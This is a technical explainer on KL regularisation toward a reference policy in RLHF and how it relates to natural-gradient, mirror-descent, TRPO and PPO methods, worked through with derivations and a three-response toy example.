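# KL regularisation toward a reference policy in RLHF, and its links to natural gradient, trust-region and variational-inference methods

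## How the KL penalty works in language-model fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model so that its responses score well on a learned measure of human preference. The training objective usually combines this score with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, most often a frozen copy of the model from just before this stage of training. This is called the KL penalty because its size depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include the penalty, but that many recipes for training reasoning models, where the reward comes from checking an answer, have turned it off.

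Older methods also use a KL divergence. Natural-gradient and trust-region methods use it to limit the size of a single training step, and variational inference minimises it to approximate a distribution that is hard to sample from. The choice of anchor, the policy from which a method measures distance, is important when comparing the penalty with these methods. A fixed anchor changes where training ends, while one that moves with the policy governs how training gets there.

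### The RLHF pipeline

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these:

π(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, written π, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

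OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in the usual order, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team first fine-tuned the pretrained model GPT-3 to imitate responses that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the pairwise comparisons in those rankings. Finally, the team trained the SFT model by reinforcement learning against the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

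RLHF collects comparisons instead of more demonstrations because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book. The survey's running example is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the labeller preferred that reply.

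To turn such choices into a number, most pipelines assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward difference of 1 means the labeller picks the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Fitting it means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction. Most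 of the responses that labellers compared for InstructGPT came from the supervised models, so the reward model was trained mainly on text from those models.

### Training on the reward

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy π samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters θ to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(x,y)], where x comes from the set of prompts and y from π. There is no example answer to imitate. The score arrives only once the response is complete, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) notes of its own reward model, and many later papers treat the whole response as one action.

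The difficulty in differentiating J is that θ itself determines which responses turn up in the average. The identity ∇π = π·∇log π gets round this, and gives

∇J(θ) = E[r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

This is the REINFORCE gradient, named after Williams's 1992 algorithm. An implementation samples responses, computes the direction in parameter space that would make each one more likely, and moves along that direction in proportion to the reward. Subtracting from the reward an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. A well-chosen amount makes the estimate less noisy. If the amount is the policy's mean reward on that prompt, the result is the advantage, which measures how much better a response is than the policy's average.

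The rest of this section uses a toy example in which a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The SFT model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its mean reward is 0.7 and the advantages are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The first REINFORCE steps therefore raise the probabilities of B and C and lower that of A. Once the mean reward passes 1, B's advantage also becomes negative. The policy that maximises reward alone always gives C.

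Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this outcome "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and they stress that a faulty reward is not the cause. When the objective is expected reward alone, any probability left on A or B lowers it, even if C really is the best response and the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

### KL divergence and its two directions

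For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the sample's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because exchanging P and Q generally changes its value, though practitioners often call it "KL distance".

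RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the reference policy and the average runs over the policy's own responses. The literature calls this the reverse KL. The forward KL is KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the responses of the reference. To see how far they can disagree, take the reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the toy case and a policy (0.69, 0.30, 0.01) that has almost stopped giving C:

- KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.69·log(0.69/0.5) + 0 + 0.01·log(0.01/0.2) ≈ 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19 nats
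- KL(π_ref‖π) = 0.5·log(0.5/0.69) + 0 + 0.2·log(0.2/0.01) ≈ −0.16 + 0.60 = 0.44 nats

The reverse KL, which RLHF uses, stays small when the policy almost drops an answer. It is an average over the policy's own responses, and the policy now rarely produces C, so C contributes little. Dropping C altogether, leaving (0.7, 0.3, 0), would bring the reverse KL to only 0.24 nats but make the forward KL infinite. In general, when a policy drops a set of responses with total probability q under the reference, the reverse KL can be as low as −log(1 − q) nats. A policy can therefore drop responses that hold half of the reference's probability with a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats.

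Reverse KL strongly penalises making rare responses common. If the reference gives a response probability 0.001, raising it to 0.5 makes the reverse KL at least 2.8 nats. If the reference gives it probability zero, any positive probability under the policy makes the reverse KL infinite. Language models ordinarily give every token some positive probability, so in practice the penalty is very large but finite. Lambert describes how a fit by reverse KL therefore tends to concentrate on some of the likely regions of the target distribution, while a fit by forward KL tends to cover them all.

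Responses are long, and nobody can sum over all of them. Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, however, the log-ratio is a sum:

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)/π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

The average of this sum over the policy's responses equals the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy over whole responses. Each term contributes, on average, the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Small differences per token add up, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens.

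An implementation samples a response from the policy, computes its log-probabilities under both the policy and the reference, and subtracts the reference's from the policy's. The reference needs no gradients, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a full pass over every sampled response can still take a lot of compute at scale. The difference can be negative for a single response, such as a sample of C in the example above, which has a log-ratio of −3.0. Only the average over many samples is sure to be zero or more.

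### The penalised objective and its optimum

The usual RLHF objective is

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The coefficient β, measured in reward per nat, sets how heavily the objective penalises KL divergence from the reference policy. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Implementations commonly include the penalty in the reward itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), for example, uses the reward r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average over the policy's responses is the objective above.

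This objective has an exact solution, and the proof takes a few lines. Fix a prompt x, and define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β):

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

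Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The two terms that contain log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The term β·log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The other term is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π*, the tilted reference, is the only optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof for an arbitrary reward function. *Agentic Monte Carlo*, a 2026 paper on black-box agents, repeats the proof and identifies it with the standard justification of variational inference. Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior.

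For the toy case with β = 1, the numerators are 0.5·e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3·e¹ ≈ 0.82 and 0.2·e² ≈ 1.48, and their sum Z is about 2.79. Dividing each numerator by Z gives the fourth column below.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Mean reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
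| KL from the reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

The first 0.32 nats of KL divergence add 0.65 to the reward, and the next 0.59 nats add only 0.41. A policy that always gives C would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. At β = 1, its reward minus the KL penalty would be 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the reference and β·log Z ≈ 1.03 for the optimum.

Under the optimal policy π*, the odds of one response over another equal the reference odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the first response's reward minus the second's. Each extra unit of reward therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 7.4 at β = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(Δr) is also the odds that a labeller prefers the first response to the second. With an unscaled Bradley–Terry reward, the odds under π* therefore equal the reference odds multiplied by the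 labellers' odds when β = 1.

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves π* unchanged, because the numerator and Z grow by the same factor. This is convenient because preference comparisons cannot determine that constant. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

Training stops changing the policy at π* because the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response. In the toy case, it is 1.03 for A (0 + 1.03), B (1 + 0.03) and C (2 − 0.97). Every advantage is therefore zero, and so is the gradient.

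A real training run does not necessarily reach π*. The proof lets π range over all possible distributions, but a network with a particular architecture may not be able to represent the best one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so developers train toward π* instead of computing it directly. Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap in one experiment, where a sentiment classifier supplied a known reward and they could estimate the optimum's reward by reweighting many samples from the reference policy. After two million training episodes, their policies still earned much less reward than the optimum at a given KL, though longer training closed most of the gap.

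### Reasons for the penalty

Developers have given three reasons for using the KL penalty, often together. The most common is that the reward model learned from a limited range of text, so its scores for very different text may be meaningless. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy from producing outputs too unlike those the reward model saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues use it to reduce over-optimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

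The penalty is also meant to preserve the reference's fluency and diversity, which the reward may not measure. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately asked labellers to judge only the target style, such as whether a continuation was positive and happy, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues also describe the penalty as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping probability spread over several responses, which encourages exploration and deters collapse onto one answer.

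The remaining reason for the penalty is stability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give stabilising optimisation and preserving existing behaviour as the common motives for KL regularisation. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty helps to stabilise learning when the reward model is noisy or wrong. Staying where the reward model is accurate and keeping the text fluent are properties of the final policy, π*, whereas stability concerns the course of training. Several other techniques in the training loop also help to keep it stable.

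### The fixed reference, the previous policy and the sampling policy

An RLHF training program may compare the current policy with up to three other policies. They can all start with the same parameters, which makes them easy to confuse.

The penalised objective uses a reference policy, π_ref, which is typically a snapshot of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. In the basic recipe, π_ref never changes.

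The previous policy, π_old, is the policy at the start of the current update. Sampling responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, and the algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio π/π_old. Large ratios make the correction unreliable, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, typically between 0.8 and 1.2. Its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), limits the KL divergence between the two policies directly. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) writes this constraint as KL(π_old‖π) ≤ δ, which uses π_old as the anchor instead of the RLHF penalty's reference policy and reverses the direction of the divergence.

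The sampling policy, μ, is the policy that generated the responses. In a simple implementation, it is the same as π_old. In large systems, one piece of software generates text while another computes gradients, and Lambert notes that synchronisation delays can make their weights differ. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore builds its trust region, the neighbourhood within which an update should be reliable, around μ.

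The terminology does not always distinguish the frozen reference policy from the older policy that PPO compares against. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the SFT reference as both a language prior and a trust region. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) distinguishes them more clearly. It notes that classical PPO uses the previous iterate as its reference, while alignment practice almost always uses the initial SFT model. *OR Else* (2026) likewise separates their roles: the frozen reference anchors training to the instruction-tuned model, while the older policy generates the current batch and is used to compute its probability ratios. Many programs use both policies. When a program takes only one gradient step per batch, though, π and π_old are equal at that step, PPO's clipping has no effect, and by Lambert's account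 the penalty toward the reference provides most of the restraint on the policy.

The toy case shows the effect of updating the reference. Training with β = 1 has its optimum at (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). If the developer makes this policy the new reference and trains to the optimum again with the same β and rewards, the second round multiplies each probability by exp(r) again and renormalises. This gives (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which is the optimum for β = 0.5 with the original reference. After five rounds, C has a probability of 0.99. Although β stays the same, each round measures the distance from a new reference, so the policy moves towards the same collapse that reward alone would produce.

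*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that replaces the initial policy in the penalty with the policy from the previous round, and acknowledges that this effectively weakens the regularisation. If the rewards stay the same and each round is trained to its optimum, n rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as a single round with coefficient β/n.

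## Natural gradient, TRPO and PPO, 1998 to 2017

Some training methods reset the reference policy to the current policy at every update, so they limit the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting policy. Researchers developed the best-known of these methods for simulated robots and video games, years before anyone used them to fine-tune a language model. The oldest, the natural gradient, also explains the effect of the KL penalty in RLHF while the policy is still close to its reference.

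### Measuring a step by its effect on the distribution

Ordinary gradient ascent adds a multiple of the gradient g to the parameters, which amounts to measuring the length of a step by how far the parameters move. That distance can be a poor guide to how much the policy changes. For a coin whose only parameter is its probability of heads, moving that probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the distribution by about 0.0002 nats, measured as KL(new‖old). Moving it from 0.01 to 0.02 produces a change of about 0.004 nats, about 20 times as much, because heads becomes twice as likely.

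Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, argued that in such parameter spaces the ordinary gradient does not point in the steepest direction, and that the natural gradient does. To derive it, compare a policy with parameters θ to one with slightly different parameters θ + δ. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π_θ‖π_θ₊δ) = −E[log π_θ₊δ(y) − log π_θ(y)]

where the average is over samples y from π_θ. A Taylor expansion of the bracket gives δᵀ∇log π + ½δᵀ(∇²log π)δ plus smaller terms. The first term averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one and so their total cannot change with θ. For the same reason, the average of −∇²log π equals the average of the outer product of ∇log π with itself. This leaves

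KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E[∇log π · ∇log πᵀ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column per parameter. It converts a small parameter change into nats. For the coin, F is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01. The formula correctly gives 0.0002 nats for the first change. It gives 0.005 for the second, which is somewhat too high because the step of 0.01 is as large as the probability itself.

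Now look for the step that raises the reward most for a given KL. To first order the gain is gᵀδ, so the problem is to maximise gᵀδ while ½δᵀFδ stays below some limit. The solution is a multiple of

F⁻¹g

The natural gradient shortens the step along directions where the distribution is sensitive to the parameters and lengthens it where the distribution is insensitive to them.

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) applied the natural gradient to reinforcement learning. One reason Kakade gave is that ordinary gradient ascent adds quantities with different units. If a parameter is in metres, its gradient is in reward per metre. Rescaling a parameter therefore changes the path of gradient ascent, although the set of available policies stays the same. Each state (a situation in which the policy must act) has its own Fisher matrix, and Kakade averaged these matrices over the states that the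 policy visits.

A problem with two states shows how much this can matter. Staying in the first state earns a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second earns 2, but the policy starts out spending 80% of its time in the first. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by how often the policy visits it. The policy therefore learns fastest to stay in the first state, visits the second even less, and learns there even more slowly. In Kakade's simulation, the share of time in the second state fell from 0.2 to 10⁻⁷ before the policy found the better option. The natural gradient removes this weighting, and it reached the optimum about ten million times sooner. Kakade integrated the exact gradient, so the result leaves out sampling noise. In Tetris, where Kakade estimated the gradient from samples, the natural gradient again did far better.

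Amari also proved that natural-gradient learning is Fisher efficient for estimating parameters from data, meaning that in the long run it does as well as the best method that sees all the data at once. Kakade pointed out that this guarantee does not extend to maximising expected reward. F describes the policy's distribution, not which actions earn high reward, so it need not match the curvature of the expected reward, even near an optimum.

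### The mirror descent form

The natural gradient becomes very simple for a tabular softmax policy, which stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each action in each state and makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With a single state, the ordinary gradient for action a is π(a)·A(a), where A is the advantage, and the Fisher matrix is diag(π) − ππᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by the list of advantages gives π(a)·A(a) again, since the advantages average to zero under the policy. The natural gradient F⁻¹g is therefore the list of advantages itself, apart from a constant that has no effect on the probabilities. A step of size η adds ηA to the logits, which means

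π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) · exp(η·A(a))

In the toy example from the previous section, the responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and advantages of −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. With a step size of 1, the ordinary gradient adds −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26 to the three logits, giving the policy (0.37, 0.35, 0.28). The natural gradient adds the full advantages, giving (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The ordinary gradient multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so it is slow to raise the probability of a good response that is still rare.

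In *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm*, Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2021) write the same update for problems with many states, using the action's total expected future reward Q in place of A. The two versions agree because Q and A differ by the same amount for every action in a state. As η grows without limit, the update becomes classical policy iteration, which puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q. For a constant η, Khodadadian and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy eventually shrinks by a constant factor per update, which depends on η and on the gap between the best and second-best actions.

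This update is also a mirror descent step. Mirror descent is a general optimisation method that maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty on the distance from the current point. When the points are policies and the distance is a KL divergence, each step solves

maximise E[A_old(a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_old), with a drawn from π

This is the penalised RLHF objective with π_old in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so, by the proof in the previous section, its solution is proportional to π_old exp(ηA). *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (Chelu, Zahavy and colleagues, 2023) shows that replacing the KL divergence with the squared Euclidean distance between action probabilities gives projected gradient ascent, which adds a multiple of Q to the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid distribution.

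### The RLHF penalty near its reference

The same quadratic approximation applies to the RLHF penalty. Let the policy sit exactly at the reference and consider a small change δ. The expected reward changes by about gᵀδ. The penalty is zero at the reference, which is also its minimum, so its gradient there is zero as well, and its matrix of second derivatives is βF. The penalised objective therefore changes by about

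gᵀδ − (β/2)·δᵀFδ

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = βFδ, and so

δ = (1/β)·F⁻¹g

The best small update under the KL penalty is a natural-gradient step of size 1/β. For a tabular softmax policy, this also holds for large updates, because the logits of the tilted reference π* equal the reference logits plus r/β. One such step from the reference therefore gives π* exactly. In the toy case with β = 1, the step produces the policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), which is also the optimum of the penalised objective. For a neural network, the step's result and the optimum agree only when the update is small, which requires β to be large relative to the spread of the rewards.

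If training continues with the reference fixed, the policy stops changing because it has already reached its optimum. A natural-gradient method instead measures each step from the current policy, which has the same effect as updating the reference after every round, so the policy keeps moving towards always answering C.

The result identifies where the maximum lies, but ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path to it than natural gradient does, so RLHF with a KL penalty is not natural-gradient training. The penalty's gradient is zero at the reference, so the first step of ordinary gradient ascent is the same as it would be without the penalty. In the toy case, a first step of size 1 leads to (0.37, 0.35, 0.28) for any β. The penalty first has an effect at the second step, where β = 1 lowers C's advantage from 1.10 to 0.81 and B's from 0.10 to slightly below zero.

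The quadratic model also gives the speed at which ordinary ascent approaches the maximum. Consider a direction in parameter space that is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. After k steps with learning rate α, the parameters have covered a fraction

1 − (1 − αβλ)ᵏ

of the way to the natural-gradient solution along that direction. With αβ = 0.01, a direction with λ = 1 is 63% of the way there after 100 steps, and a direction with λ = 0.01 only 1%. The penalty thus takes hold first where the parameters strongly affect the distribution. Along insensitive directions the policy keeps following the raw reward gradient for a long time, and a run that stops early may never feel the penalty there.

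### From small steps to guaranteed improvement

The natural gradient supplies a direction, but it leaves the length of the step open. To choose a safe length, one needs to know how the performance of a new policy relates to measurements made under the old one. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, laid the groundwork with what researchers now call the performance-difference identity. In a task where the policy takes many actions in sequence, and where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less,

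J(π) = J(π_old) + E[Σₜ γᵗ·A_old(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the states and actions come from running the new policy π. The new policy's gain is the sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. To prove this, write each advantage as the immediate reward plus γ times the old policy's value of the next state, minus its value of the current state. When one adds these up along a path, the value of every intermediate state appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is the new policy's total reward minus the old policy's value at the start.

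For a language model that picks one token at a time, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. The identity requires states that the new policy reaches, but before the update, samples are available only from the old policy. The usual remedy is to use a surrogate objective L(π), which evaluates the new policy's choices at the states the old policy visited. L has the same value and gradient as J at π_old, so it is reliable for small changes. It becomes inaccurate when a new choice early in the text leads to continuations that the old policy rarely produced.

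Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration controls this error by mixing policies. It finds a policy π′ that mostly picks high-advantage actions, then follows π′ with a small probability α and the old policy otherwise. Adopting π′ outright can make performance much worse if π′ errs at even a few states. They proved that performance must improve if α is small enough. Let G be the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, with values scaled to lie between 0 and R. Choosing α = (1−γ)G/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least G²/(8R). For R = 1, γ = 0.99 and G = 0.1, α is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.001, so progress under this guarantee is very slow.

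### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended this guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies. Their bound is

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C·max KL(π_old‖π), where C = 4γ·A_max/(1−γ)²

The maximum is over all states, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. One of the paper's proofs explains the form of the penalty. Suppose the two policies pick different actions at any given state with probability at most α. The surrogate L correctly accounts for their first disagreement, so an error arises only when they disagree at least twice, which makes it proportional to α². The square of this disagreement probability is no larger than the KL divergence.

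The right-hand side of the bound equals J(π_old) at π = π_old, so any policy that raises the right-hand side raises the true performance by at least as much. Repeating this step with exact advantages produces a sequence of policies whose performance never decreases.

The constant makes this impractical. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of only 0.01 nats costs 396 in the bound. As γ approaches 1, meaning no discounting, C grows without limit and the bound becomes empty. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint, which became TRPO:

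maximise L(π) subject to average KL(π_old‖π) ≤ δ

TRPO limits the average KL divergence over visited states to δ, which was 0.01 in all its experiments. It uses the average instead of the maximum because enforcing a separate constraint at every state is impractical. This practical version loses the original guarantee of monotonic improvement. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee, that a step under an average constraint can reduce performance by at most an amount that depends on δ.

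To solve the constrained problem, TRPO uses the approximations from the start of this section, a linear one for L and ½δᵀFδ for the KL divergence. (Here δ is the parameter change; below, it is again the KL limit.) The search direction is then the natural gradient, s = F⁻¹g. Inverting F to compute it is infeasible for large networks. Even TRPO's network for Atari games, with 33,500 parameters, has a Fisher matrix of over a billion entries. TRPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which solves Fs = g approximately using only products of F with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten such products were enough, and they computed them on a tenth of the data, so the added computation was roughly that of one more gradient.

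TRPO then sets the step length to √(2δ/sᵀFs), at which the approximate KL divergence equals the limit δ. Since the approximation can be wrong, TRPO computes the actual divergence and surrogate, and shrinks the step until the constraint holds and the surrogate improves. Without this line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that badly degraded the policy. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes TRPO as a natural-gradient step whose size comes from the KL limit, followed by a check.

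TRPO differs from Kakade's method mainly in that it fixes the divergence per update instead of the step size. Schulman and colleagues compared the two on simulated robots, using the best of many step sizes for Kakade's method. That method did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to make a hopping or walking robot move forward, while TRPO learned both. A fixed step size corresponds to a fixed penalty coefficient, so the experiment is evidence that no single coefficient suits a whole training run. On Atari, TRPO beat earlier methods on only some of the seven games.

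When RLHF treats the whole response as one action, the error that TRPO bounds is zero. The only state is the prompt, and the policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the surrogate L equals the true objective J for every policy. Staying near the old policy is still useful because large ratios π/π_old make the estimate of L unreliable. Suppose the new policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that had probability 0.001 under the old one. A batch of 100 responses sampled from the old policy will probably not contain it, and the estimate will then leave out half of the new policy's behaviour. If the batch does contain it, that one response gets a weight of 500.

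### PPO's clipped ratio and adaptive penalty

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it does not work with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or that share parameters between the policy and the value estimate. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried to get similar reliability using only ordinary gradient steps. PPO makes several passes over each batch sampled from π_old, then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy. The paper gives two ways to keep the policy from moving too far during those passes.

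The first limits the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) for each sampled action. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range by the nearest end of the range, and ε is typically 0.2. While ρ is inside the range, both terms are the same and the gradient is that of the unclipped surrogate. Outside the range there are four cases, shown here for advantages of 1 and −1.

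| Advantage | Ratio | ρ·A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5, above the range | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.5, below the range | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Gradient raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.5, below the range | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |
| −1 | 1.5, above the range | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Gradient lowers its probability |

In the first and third rows, the policy has already moved far in the direction given by the sign of the advantage. The minimum is then constant, so moving further does not increase the objective. In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because an update for another action shifted shared parameters. The minimum selects the unclipped term, whose gradient corrects the error. Clipping without the minimum would remove the gradient in these rows too and leave the error uncorrected.

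Clipping does not put a hard limit on the ratio. One large gradient step can move ρ from 1 to well outside the range, where the clipped term has zero gradient and so does not move ρ back. Updates for other actions can also push it further out. The range is the same for every action, whatever its probability, which causes problems with the large vocabularies of language models.

PPO's second form subtracts β·KL(π_old‖π) from the surrogate and adjusts β between updates. If the measured divergence is below the user's chosen target divided by 1.5, β halves, and if it is above 1.5 times the target, β doubles. The starting value hardly matters because β adapts quickly. This β differs from the coefficient of the RLHF penalty because it controls how far the policy moves in one update, after which the new policy becomes π_old.

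Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million time steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

| Method | Best setting tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target of 0.01 nats | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 3 | 0.72 |

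Having some limit mattered far more than which limit was used, although the negative score in the first row comes from a single task on which the unrestricted policy did much worse than random. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the clipping score to 0.70, below the best score of either penalty. The adaptive penalty scored only slightly higher than the best fixed one, so these tasks offer little support for the paper's view that a fixed coefficient is not enough. Clipping was also the simplest to implement, and it became the standard form of PPO.

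Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that a KL surrogate reproduces PPO's clipped gradient exactly if each sample has its own coefficient, which depends on its ratio and advantage. On five robot tasks, the KL and clipped versions gave indistinguishable training curves. The coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping range, as the gradient of a penalty on KL(π‖π_old) illustrates. In that gradient, a sample with ratio ρ and advantage A has weight ρ·(A − β·log ρ). Inside the range, β = 0 gives the ordinary gradient. Just above the range, at ρ = 1.2 with A = 1, cancelling the gradient takes β = 1/log 1.2, or about 5.5.

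### The direction of the divergence

These methods do not agree on the order of the two policies in the KL divergence.

| Method | Measure of change | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | ½δᵀFδ | Current policy |
| Mirror descent | KL(π‖π_old) | Previous policy |
| TRPO | KL(π_old‖π) | Previous policy |
| PPO, adaptive penalty | KL(π_old‖π) | Previous policy |
| PPO, clipping | Ratio π/π_old of each sampled action | Previous policy |
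| RLHF penalty | KL(π‖π_ref) | Fixed reference |

For small steps, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence makes almost no difference. Both divergences are zero with zero gradient when the policies coincide, and both have the Fisher matrix F as their matrix of second derivatives there, so they first differ in the third-order terms. When the coin's probability of heads goes from 0.50 to 0.51, the two divergences agree to several decimal places. When it goes from 0.01 to 0.02, KL(new‖old) is 0.0039 nats and KL(old‖new) is 0.0031. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which restates TRPO's improvement bound for language models trained on verifiable rewards, notes that the bound also holds with the divergence reversed, because the underlying inequality limits the disagreement between two policies by either divergence.

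The argument depends on the policies being close. TRPO and PPO keep them close by design, but when the reference is fixed, the policy moves further from it as training goes on, and the third-order terms can then dominate. In the previous section's example of a policy that had almost stopped giving one of its answers, the two divergences were 0.19 and 0.44 nats.

### KL-penalised PPO as an approximate natural gradient

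Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) show in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* that one update of KL-penalised PPO, with the KL in either direction, is approximately a natural-gradient step of size 1/β. The derivation is the one given above for the RLHF penalty, with π_old as the reference policy. It assumes that the inner passes over the batch maximise the penalised surrogate. A single gradient step from π_old would be an ordinary policy-gradient step, unaffected by the penalty.

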